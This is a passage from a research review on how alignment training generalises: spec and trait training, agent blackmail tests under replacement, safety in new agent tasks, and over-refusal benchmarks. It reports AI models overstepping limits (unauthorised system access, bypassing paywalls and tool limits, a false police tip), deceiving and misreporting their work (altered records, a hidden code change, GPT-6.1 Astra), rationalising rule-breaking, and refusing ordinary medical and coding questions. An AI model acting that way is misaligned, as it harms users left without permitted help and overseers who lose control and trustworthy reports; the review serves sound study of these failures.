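Li and colleagues also tested their method on agents that face replacement, in scenarios related to the blackmail test. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, explaining how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short chats, whereas in the test the model read company email and could leak secrets or endanger an employee.

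The table gives the share of runs with a harmful action. The figures in brackets are from Baines and colleagues, who tested the published models again:

| Training added | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Chats with reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then the same chats | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

The training in the middle row imitates the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but omits its reinforcement learning. The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the chats, and the documents lowered the rate on the second measurement by only about 3 points.

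More chats can also partly replace the documents. When the researchers increased the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. But without them, it needed about ten times as many chats to do as well.

Li and colleagues tested whether reasons matter by comparing three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, split them into more detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions, but the explanations did more to stop the models from reinterpreting a rule to justify breaking it. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Some of the benefit of giving reasons may therefore come from the added detail, but probably not all of it.

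### Reciting a principle without acting on it

A model may be able to explain its principles and still ignore them. Baines and colleagues studied this with an invented job in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

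In tests where the motives conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk put profit first, the rate fell to 13%. But the model recited the charter, and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

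The odds calculation makes this collapse less surprising. The ambiguous examples give no evidence about motive, so every informative example favoured profit. Even if each one multiplied the odds in favour of profit by only 1.1, 164 of them would multiply the odds by about 6 million, so a learner that reasoned well should have shifted towards profit. This is still a problem for developers, who can't easily guarantee that fewer than one example in fifty rewards the wrong motive.

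The agent results were less affected by contrary examples. When these examples made up 2% of the data, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% after training on documents, compared with 65% without documents. When they made up 20%, however, the rate was 67%, the same as before any of this training.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can make up for missing examples. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven clauses in their charter. Documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these clauses without showing anyone apply them. In another experiment, further fine-tuning on some rules of an invented programming language generally made models follow the other rules less. Written principles seem to help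 with cases that the examples leave out, but much less than examples would.

Later training can also remove the effect of documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, or on the same number about badly behaved ones. They then trained the models to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training. The documents had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions close to their content. In realistic chats, the two models scored about the same on most tests. As agents, they did no better or worse on average than a model trained without the documents.

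This seems to conflict with the work on Claude, where stories about good AIs reduced misbehaviour, but the setups differed. The Claude models had only light chat training after the stories, and OpenAI's models had no examples of good conduct to connect the documents to the assistant. OpenAI also notes that its documents were all of one kind, and that documents about a model's own spec might work better.

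*It's Just a Small Weapon* describes a harsher test. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written in one unusual form. Halfway through this second stage, the model answered 60% of these requests harmfully, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution training. By the end, the two rates were about equal.

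Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the constitution argued in its reasoning that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without it. Learning principles had apparently taught it to find excuses for breaking rules as well as to follow them. Directly rewarding harm is an extreme case, but flawed rewards can have a similar effect by accident.

Explaining the rules made little difference here, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But the explanations were weak. The reason given for not helping anyone cause serious harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A better reason, such as the suffering of the victims, might have made more difference, though nobody has tested this.

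### Rewarding traits

A developer can also reward good conduct without teaching a policy first. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published in June 2026. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and careful planning when something could go badly wrong. They combined these with 12 domains, from medicine and law to games and creative writing.

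For each training conversation, a language model received a description of one trait and one domain and wrote a difficult situation and criteria for a good answer. In one example, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer retracts the claim, explains what the evidence supports and doesn't invent another source.

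These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations built separately from the training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

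The reward criteria mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and instruction-following, and it did not significantly improve on any of ten representative evaluations. With the trait rewards, seven of the ten improved. This resembles the result for Claude's honeypots, where better answers helped far more than simply covering the right situation.

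In another experiment, all the trait conversations concerned health. The model still did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of the gains were significant. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is strong evidence that good conduct can spread from one subject to another, but weaker evidence that one trait leads to another, because honesty about a medical trial and honesty about a coding task are arguably the same trait.

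Some of the trait-trained model's gains come from refusing more often. On a set of alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. In everyday conversations it nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%. To allow for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on test items that neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

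That average includes seven evaluations of the trained traits themselves, where scores rose by about 0.20. Scores on the other 13 rose by only about 0.06, and two of those 13, on deceptive reasoning and on scheming, barely changed once refusals were excluded. Gains were also smaller on realistic material, averaging 3.6 points on 16 evaluations drawn from real use, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The training seems to have improved conduct broadly, but by less in ordinary use than the headline figure.

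### Whether alignment is one trait

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested one possible explanation for the results, that a single underlying quality, "alignment", produces good conduct of every kind. They scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. If one quality determined all the scores, the models would rank in much the same order on every evaluation, and the average would be close to 1.

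This is more than chance, because randomly shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03. But it is a weak relationship. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared quality *g* and something specific to the evaluation:

scoreᵢ = a × g + eᵢ,

where every score and *g* have a variance of 1, and the specific parts eᵢ are unrelated to *g* and to one another. The correlation between any two evaluations is then a². If a² is 0.107, the shared quality accounts for roughly 11% of the differences between models on a typical evaluation. The other 89% is specific to that evaluation or noise.

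The researchers also report that one common factor, the first principal component, explains 28.2% of the variation. With only 13 models, even shuffled scores produce a factor that explains 15% to 21%, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the shared signal also comes from general ability, since the average correlation fell to 0.063 after the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and coding.

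The true relationship may be stronger than the measured one, because all 13 models came from one developer and probably had similar training, which leaves fewer differences to measure. Some evaluations were strongly correlated. For example, scores for the trained traits had a correlation of 0.84 with scores on a separate test of deception. But two tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, were not strongly correlated even with each other. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that scores well on one or two alignment tests will do well on the rest.

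Weak correlations don't contradict the broad gains from trait training, because training can improve many kinds of conduct at once even if released models that do well on one don't usually do well on another. Similarly, regular exercise could improve fitness, sleep and mood even though the three might vary fairly independently from person to person. The experiments are much stronger evidence for a training method with broad effects than for a single alignment trait.

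### Principles need interpretation

Written principles, like labelled examples, are compatible with many different boundaries. In one of OpenAI's test conversations, a user who is stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calming films. The baseline model listed films. The trait-trained model first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, then suggested some films. Most doctors would probably prefer the second, but a list of principles that included both respect for the user's wishes and concern for their safety wouldn't determine which answer to give.

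*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts by giving 12 leading models more than 300,000 generated scenarios that forced a choice between values. It found that the specs contained contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and passages too vague to separate better answers from worse ones. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the spec were 5 to 13 times as common. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that when principles conflict, the people or algorithms that rank a model's answers have to use their own discretion, so the model learns their interpretation along with the written principles.

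Defenders of principles can reply that people have the same difficulty with laws, and that developers can use disagreement between models to find passages that need clarifying. Developers can also add cases to settle the hardest conflicts, as Jin and colleagues recommend. This brings back the problem of coverage, but probably in a milder form, because one case about respecting a patient's wishes can guide the model in many others if it understands the reason for the decision.

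### Developers testing their own methods

Most of the encouraging results come from people with a stake in the method. OpenAI staff ran the trait study on OpenAI models and used several internal evaluations. Li and colleagues worked with Anthropic, which trains its own models on documents about a constitution. Even without a commercial interest, researchers who design a method tend to choose tests that suit it.

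This concern has some good answers. OpenAI published its negative result on documents about AI behaviour, and the trait study used many benchmarks from outside the company. Li and colleagues released their trained models, and Baines and colleagues used them to confirm the main agent results almost exactly. The trait study will be harder for outsiders to check because it depends on OpenAI's own models and training data.

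Outside checks can also find mistakes that a method's inventors missed. Li and colleagues reported that their method held up well against contrary examples. Their graph for Qwen2.5 showed a rate of harmful actions of about 50% with no contrary examples, but another graph in the same paper showed 5%. Baines and colleagues measured 3% in the released model and 6% in a model they trained themselves. The 50% starting point left the rate little room to rise, which made the method look much more robust than it was.

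## Whether safe conduct carries over to new agent tasks

Training on principles made agents less likely to blackmail people or leak documents, in tests where the right choice was mostly to leave something alone. Most of an agent's work isn't like that. If someone asks an agent to add a customer to a sales database, the request is harmless and refusing it would be a mistake. The risk is in how the agent does it. It might save a person's private phone number without telling anyone, or enter a plainly fake email address.

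For an agent, the policy π(u | o, θ) replaces B(x), because a refusal rate can't measure whether the agent acts safely. The policy gives the probability that the agent takes action *u* after observing *o* when its task is θ. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) divide a policy's safety into risk avoidance and risk handling. Risk avoidance means staying out of situations the agent knows are forbidden, as when a drone stays out of restricted airspace. Risk handling means coping with problems that arise anyway, such as a gust of wind or a phishing email.

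An agent has many more chances than a chatbot to make a mistake. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the agent gets through 100 steps without an unsafe action only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Developers can't demonstrate every task in advance, so they train on some and hope that safe conduct carries over to the others.

### When a small change of task needs a large change of plan

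Several earlier studies found that agents often learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely. Slutzky and colleagues ask whether better training could fix this, and argue that the problem is at least partly that safety is inherently harder to generalise.

Suppose a drone has to reach a point behind a tower, and the target moves a metre to the left. A drone that ignores obstacles needs almost the same path as before, but one that must avoid the tower may now have to pass it on the left instead of the right, which is a completely different path.

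The Lipschitz constant measures this kind of sensitivity. For a function *f*, it is the largest value of

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖

over all pairs of different inputs *a* and *b* (strictly, the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds). For f(x) = 3x it is 3, because moving the input from 1 to 1.1 moves the output from 3 to 3.3.

Here the function maps each task to the right behaviour for it. If the most similar trained task is at distance *d* from a new one, the right behaviour for the two tasks can differ by up to the Lipschitz constant times *d*. A larger constant therefore tends to make generalisation harder, although it describes only the steepest part of the function.

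### The theorem

The theorem concerns one of the simplest kinds of agent, a controller for a linear system. The heating in a house is a reasonable example. Let xₜ be how far each room is from its target temperature at time *t*, uₜ the adjustments to the radiators, and wₜ disturbances such as an open window. Then

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ.

The matrix A determines how much of a deviation persists to the next step, B how the radiators affect the rooms, and D how disturbances enter. The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the sum of discomfort weighted by Q and fuel weighted by R. Q defines the task, since one household may care most about the nursery and another about the study. R is the same for every task.

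A controller is a matrix K that turns the current state into an action, u = Kx. The unrestricted controller, K_free(Q), has the lowest average cost when disturbances are random. The safe controller, K_safe(Q), has the lowest cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size, a requirement that control theorists call H∞-robustness. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_free), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

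Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how nearly A, B and R reach their extremes in the same direction. The safe controller is at least *c* times as sensitive to a change of task as the unrestricted one, and *c* can be arbitrarily large, depending on the system. The analysis assumes that the learner has mastered every trained task perfectly, so more practice on those tasks would not remove the difficulty.

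The proof requires ‖A‖ to be fairly small and all four matrices to be symmetric and to commute (the order of multiplication makes no difference). A bigger weakness is that *c* can fall below 1, and then the theorem no longer shows that the safe controller is the more sensitive one. In one experiment, ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, which gives c = 0.243/‖A‖. That is 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05 but only 0.7 when it is 0.35. The guarantee is strongest for systems whose deviations die out almost at once without control, which are not the systems that most need a safe controller.

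A one-room house shows what the Lipschitz constant can miss. Let A = 0.1 and B = D = R = 1, so that the task is one number, *q*, between 0 and 1. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the unrestricted controller's correction grows gradually from 0 to 0.05 per degree of deviation. The safe controller's correction reaches 0.1 when *q* is 0.09, which is enough to cancel all the deviation that would have persisted, and it stays there. At its steepest, the safe controller is 11 times as sensitive to *q* as the unrestricted one. But its correction is constant over the other 91% of the range, where a learner could find it easier to learn than the unrestricted controller's.

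Larger systems fit the theory better. In random systems with four and eight dimensions, the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently higher for the safe controller than for the unrestricted one, even when *c* was below 1 or the theorem's other conditions failed. Slutzky and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict controllers for new tasks in ten dimensions. The average squared error, relative to the squared size of the correct answer, was 12.7% for safe controllers and 0.14% for unrestricted ones.

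The difference was similar but smaller for a simulated quadcopter that learned to fly to 30 targets and then had to reach ten new ones. On the new targets, its error was 0.25% when it imitated an unrestricted teacher, 1.4% when the teacher avoided 25 forbidden boxes, and 1.9% when the teacher had trained against gusts. On the trained targets, all three errors were below 0.01%.

### The same comparison with a language model

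The third experiment used a language-model agent that fills in forms in a customer database, with 30 types of task, such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state. The researchers thought most of the original benchmark's safety rules were arbitrary (one required the agent to fill in the job title before the first name), so they wrote seven of their own. For example, the agent had to tell the user before saving personal or otherwise critical data, and give a warning before entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits.

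GPT-5.2 acted as the teacher. It did each type of task nine times with the rules in its instructions and nine times without them. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of a small Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion parameters, on one set of demonstrations or the other. They trained on 24 types of task and kept six for testing. The students never saw the rules, so a student of the safe teacher had to work them out from its behaviour. The table shows how often a student's action differed from its teacher's:

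| Teacher | Trained types of task, new examples | New types of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with safety rules | 16.48% | 25.94% |
| GPT-5.2 without them | 15.77% | 16.93% |

The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the types of task used in training. On new types, the error rose by 9.5 points with the safe teacher and by 1.2 points with the other. These figures are averages over eight repetitions, and the difference on new tasks is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations.

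These error rates count every action that does not match the teacher's character for character, whether or not it is unsafe. Warnings are free text, so a student that warned the user at the right moment but in different words would be marked wrong. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the other teacher took 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps that the rules called for. If the students worded most of those steps differently on new tasks, that alone could explain the whole 9-point gap. On trained tasks, by contrast, they had already seen seven examples of what to write.

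Counting missed warnings would be a better measure, and the researchers already had software that could check whether an agent had followed the rules. The test was easy in another respect, because every task involved creating or updating one of the same five kinds of record. Moving from customer records to a company's payroll would be a much bigger change for an agent.

### Whether the difficulty is inherent

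The theorem covers only risk handling in linear control, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for generalisation error instead of bounding the error itself. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and their experiments test some cases the theorem does not cover. But every experiment trains the agent by imitation, and an agent that could try actions and receive feedback might learn the purpose of the rules. The language model was also very small by current standards, and a larger one would have more knowledge of, for example, what counts as personal data.

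"Inherent" is too strong a word for the difficulty in the database tasks, where the safe behaviour is the ordinary behaviour plus some warnings, and the same seven rules apply to every task. A model that represented the job and the rules separately would need to learn very little for a new job. The earlier count of labels also depended on whether a model learns every combination separately or learns each factor once. Slutzky and colleagues similarly recommend looking for representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution. If such representations exist, the difficulty comes more from how the model learns than from safety itself. A simple first test would be to give the student the seven rules in its instructions, as the teacher had them.

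There is also direct evidence that safe conduct can transfer. Training on advice to human users nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct as an agent in three tests. Adding unused tool definitions to chat data helped somewhat. OpenAI's trait training on health conversations also made a model more honest about impossible coding tasks.

These results show that safe conduct can carry over to new tasks, but they don't contradict the database experiment. Those tests mostly check whether an agent will do something plainly wrong, such as blackmail, and the right answer is the same in almost any job. The database rules require a particular precaution at a particular step, which varies with the form. A general disposition may well carry over more easily than a particular precaution. Nobody seems to have compared the two in one experiment.

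More evidence of transfer comes from accidents in several cybersecurity exercises, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but an outside partner had left it open by mistake. In its assessment, Anthropic identifies two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, for instance by concluding that the real internet is a simulation. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. In Anthropic's simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

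The newer models' training differed in many ways, so the drop from 80% to 30% can't be attributed entirely to the added tasks, and 30% is still high. In a replication of the worst incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. Anthropic's pre-release audits missed the problem because nobody had tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

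### Unintended actions on real websites

Cybersecurity exercises are unusual because the model's job is to break in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four groups of milder incidents. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

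The tasks were ordinary, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean developer forum's summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't finish the task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

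No refusal test would have detected these incidents, because the tasks were harmless and the model was right to accept them. The incidents also show that models with extensive safety training still do things during routine work that almost any human assistant would know not to do.

These examples are much weaker evidence about generalisation in the strict sense. They don't show how often Claude stops when it meets such a restriction, because they don't include the total number of cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a rate. In the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. But that was another cybersecurity exercise, with the usual safeguards switched off, and is weak evidence about web searches. A test of generalisation would also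 have to compare tasks like those in Claude's safety training with tasks unlike them.

By the forum's account, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the prompts had stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. In Li and Zhao's terms, nobody had told the model its authority A. Anthropic's experiments on the earlier incidents suggest that such information affects some models more than others. When Anthropic replayed Claude Opus 4.7's incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Stronger hints that the systems were real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions would help, but people give agents vague tasks every day, and agents have to behave acceptably on those too.

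Another explanation is that the model's conduct did generalise from training, but training had rewarded the wrong conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning tasks which a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In the spring, the company had flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for various faults. A model that has often been rewarded for getting round obstacles might do the same when the obstacle is a paywall.

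To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can have this effect, but it used a far higher concentration of them than ordinary training would. Anthropic offered this as only a partial explanation of the cybersecurity incidents, and it is a guess that it also applies to the website cases. If it does, repairing the training tasks should help more than adding examples of safe conduct on more kinds of task, because the added examples would not remove the cause.

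In Anthropic's case studies from the summer of 2026, agents also altered records, hid a code change and coached a human to act on their behalf. In some of these cases, the agent pursued its own aim against the user's instructions. This differs from persistence, and the same training might not fix both.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, describes reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and didn't tell people what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks and used apps without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Cross (2026),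 in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, says the model failed to meet standards for scope, authorisation and honest reporting.

OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. The episode therefore fits one of Slutzky and colleagues' conclusions, that an agent that can do new tasks will not necessarily do them safely. It also shows that testing before release can catch such faults, at least when they are frequent or serious enough.

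It is much less clear why the failures arose. The reports don't give failure rates or identify the tasks the model failed on, so we can't tell whether those tasks were unlike its training. The model could have lacked examples of asking permission, or its training could have rewarded finishing the job by any means. OpenAI had also recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, which may have led it to hold back a model that it would have released a year earlier.

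Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". An agent that stopped at every obstacle would never exceed its authority, but it would finish very little. This is the agent version of the trade-off between unsafe responses and over-refusal, and it is harder to measure. A tester can easily write a harmless request that a chatbot should answer, but testing an agent requires deciding which obstacles the agent should work around, such as a broken link, and which should make it stop and ask, such as a login page. People who give agents work often haven't decided this themselves.

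## Helpfulness outside the tested requests

Harmless requests to chat assistants are as varied as harmful ones, and a developer can label only a small sample of them as ones to answer, so the model has to generalise from that sample too. Examples about cookery, coding and history essays don't settle whether it should tell a novelist how a poison works or a shopkeeper how shoplifters operate. A needless refusal usually does much less damage than help with a weapon, but a model has far more chances to refuse needlessly.

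### How many harmless requests a model turns away

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a model refuses 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, 999 are harmless, and the model refuses 999 × 0.02, or about 20, of them. It therefore turns away about 20 harmless requests for each harmful one it receives. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful and *r* is the over-refusal rate, the general figure is

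r × (1 − p) / p.

Even if this model refuses every harmful request, only about 1 in 21 of its refusals is correct. For half of them to be correct, the over-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The 2% is an average over everything people ask, while over-refusal tests use only harmless requests that look dangerous. Suppose 1 harmless request in 100 looks dangerous, and a model refuses 20% of those and none of the rest. It would do poorly on the test, with a 20% refusal rate, but it would refuse only 0.2% of harmless requests overall, or two for each harmful request. A model could also do well on the test and still refuse requests that nobody thought looked dangerous. An overall rate of 2% is plausible, since the trait-trained OpenAI model described earlier refused 2.7% of everyday conversations, although some of those refusals may have been correct.

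### Tests made from harmful requests

*XSTest*'s 250 handwritten questions soon became too easy for leading models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write its requests instead. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, produced harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each one as five requests meant to look dangerous but be safe to answer. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. If they flagged one, a further model answered it, and the request still went into the benchmark if the three judged the answer safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

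The voting models were nearly as accurate as human experts, but they passed 16% of the unsafe requests. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the final requests are harmful. That is about 1,450 of the 80,000 requests, which is more than the hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so the hard subset may contain a much higher share of them than the full set, and some refusals counted as mistakes may be correct.

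The scores date from 2024 and are now out of date. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard subset, and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so most models of that period were safer only because they refused more requests of all kinds.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a harder test of about 1,100 requests in 44 categories. One language model wrote harmless requests that looked unsafe, and another criticised them. The researchers kept only requests that at least one model in a pool refused, and human annotators then checked the test set. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than half of these requests.

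Zhang and colleagues also ran the same models on several tests. On average, the models refused 6.2% of the requests in *OR-Bench*, 12.1% in *XSTest* and 40.5% in *FalseReject*. A single over-refusal score therefore mostly reflects how the tester chose the requests, and none of the three figures estimates how often users get a needless refusal.

Measured helpfulness also depends on how partial answers are scored. Mistral-7B complied fully with 82.1% of the *FalseReject* requests, but the figure rises to 99.5% if it includes answers that gave safe help while holding something back. In a test with only two categories, answer and refusal, those partial answers have to be counted as one or the other.

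*FalseReject* also includes training data, which allows a small test of how far helpfulness generalises. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 ordinary examples, with and without about 1,300 *FalseReject* examples. The added examples raised the share of full or partial answers from 57.4% to 98.8% on *FalseReject*, but only from 44.6% to 64.7% on *OR-Bench*'s hard subset, so about half of the improvement carried over to another benchmark's harmless requests. This is a better result than the political contrast pairs produced on *XSTest*. However, the score on *FalseReject* is near-perfect partly because the training answers all separate a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, and the metric counts that kind of answer as a success.

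In a version of the model trained on long reasoning, the same kind of data raised the share of safe responses to one standard set of harmful requests from 17.1% to 100%, even though every added request was supposed to be harmless. The added answers explained where the danger would begin, which a label alone doesn't do.

### Refusals far from any listed harm

*OR-Bench* and *FalseReject* both start from categories of harm, so they sample harmless requests close to known harms. Results from 2026 show that leading models also refuse requests far from those harms.

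Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Anthropic's model ordinary medical exam and research questions, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers:

| Test | Questions | Claude Fable 5 refused | Claude Opus 4.8 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
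| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text only) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 refused none of these questions. Fable 5 correctly answered 96.6% of the MedQA questions it did not refuse. It missed 258 questions, mostly by refusing, and 215 of those were answered correctly by all three other models in the study, so the difficulty of the questions does not explain its refusals.

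RareBench lists a patient's symptoms and asks for likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused almost every case of inherited metabolic disease in children but answered many cases of autoimmune disease in adults. With a more neutral prompt, the model still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and refused a third. Okonkwo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including mentions of early death, but found no rule that predicted every refusal.

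A separate filter probably made most of these refusals. They usually contained no text, and 39 of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA contained substantial clinical reasoning that was then cut off. The fault may therefore lie in a classifier's training labels rather than the model's, though doctors' questions go unanswered in either case.

*GlobeBench* (2026) tests whether a model can simulate an environment in text, for instance by predicting what a program or game will do next. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2% of the items, and the newer Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code, where Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are more likely to intervene, but only 11 of 334 about games.

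*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested models on choices between a sure option and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one version on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first, although the order has no bearing on whether the request is harmful. Two slightly older models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, refused none of the choices, so testing the previous generation would not have revealed this fault.

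These results come mainly from Claude models used through an API, and they don't show how often users of Anthropic's apps get such refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from several countries on 141 protein-design requests. The requests come in groups of three, with the same task set for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

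A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model refuses the right requests, so Weidener and colleagues also used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = (share refused of the requests to refuse) − (share refused of the requests to answer).

J is the share of requests a model correctly refuses, out of those it should refuse, minus the share it wrongly refuses, out of those it should answer. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so its extra refusals were of requests it should have answered.

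J is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. *RefusalBench* bases each request's risk level on the target protein and its source organism. One of its dual-use requests is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be useful in a diagnostic test or a treatment. A model that answered this request would score lower, although many biologists would want the answer.

The safety index introduced on 1 December in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids most such disputes by covering only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type, and gives refusals more weight. It leaves out subjects where the right response depends on judgement or context, such as bias and data privacy. This makes the scores easier to defend but removes many of the requests on which a model is most likely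 to be wrongly cautious.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Some needless refusals happen because the developer has asked the model to guess why a user wants information. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building a bomb. A model trained either to comply or to refuse has to respond to all such users as if they had the same purpose.

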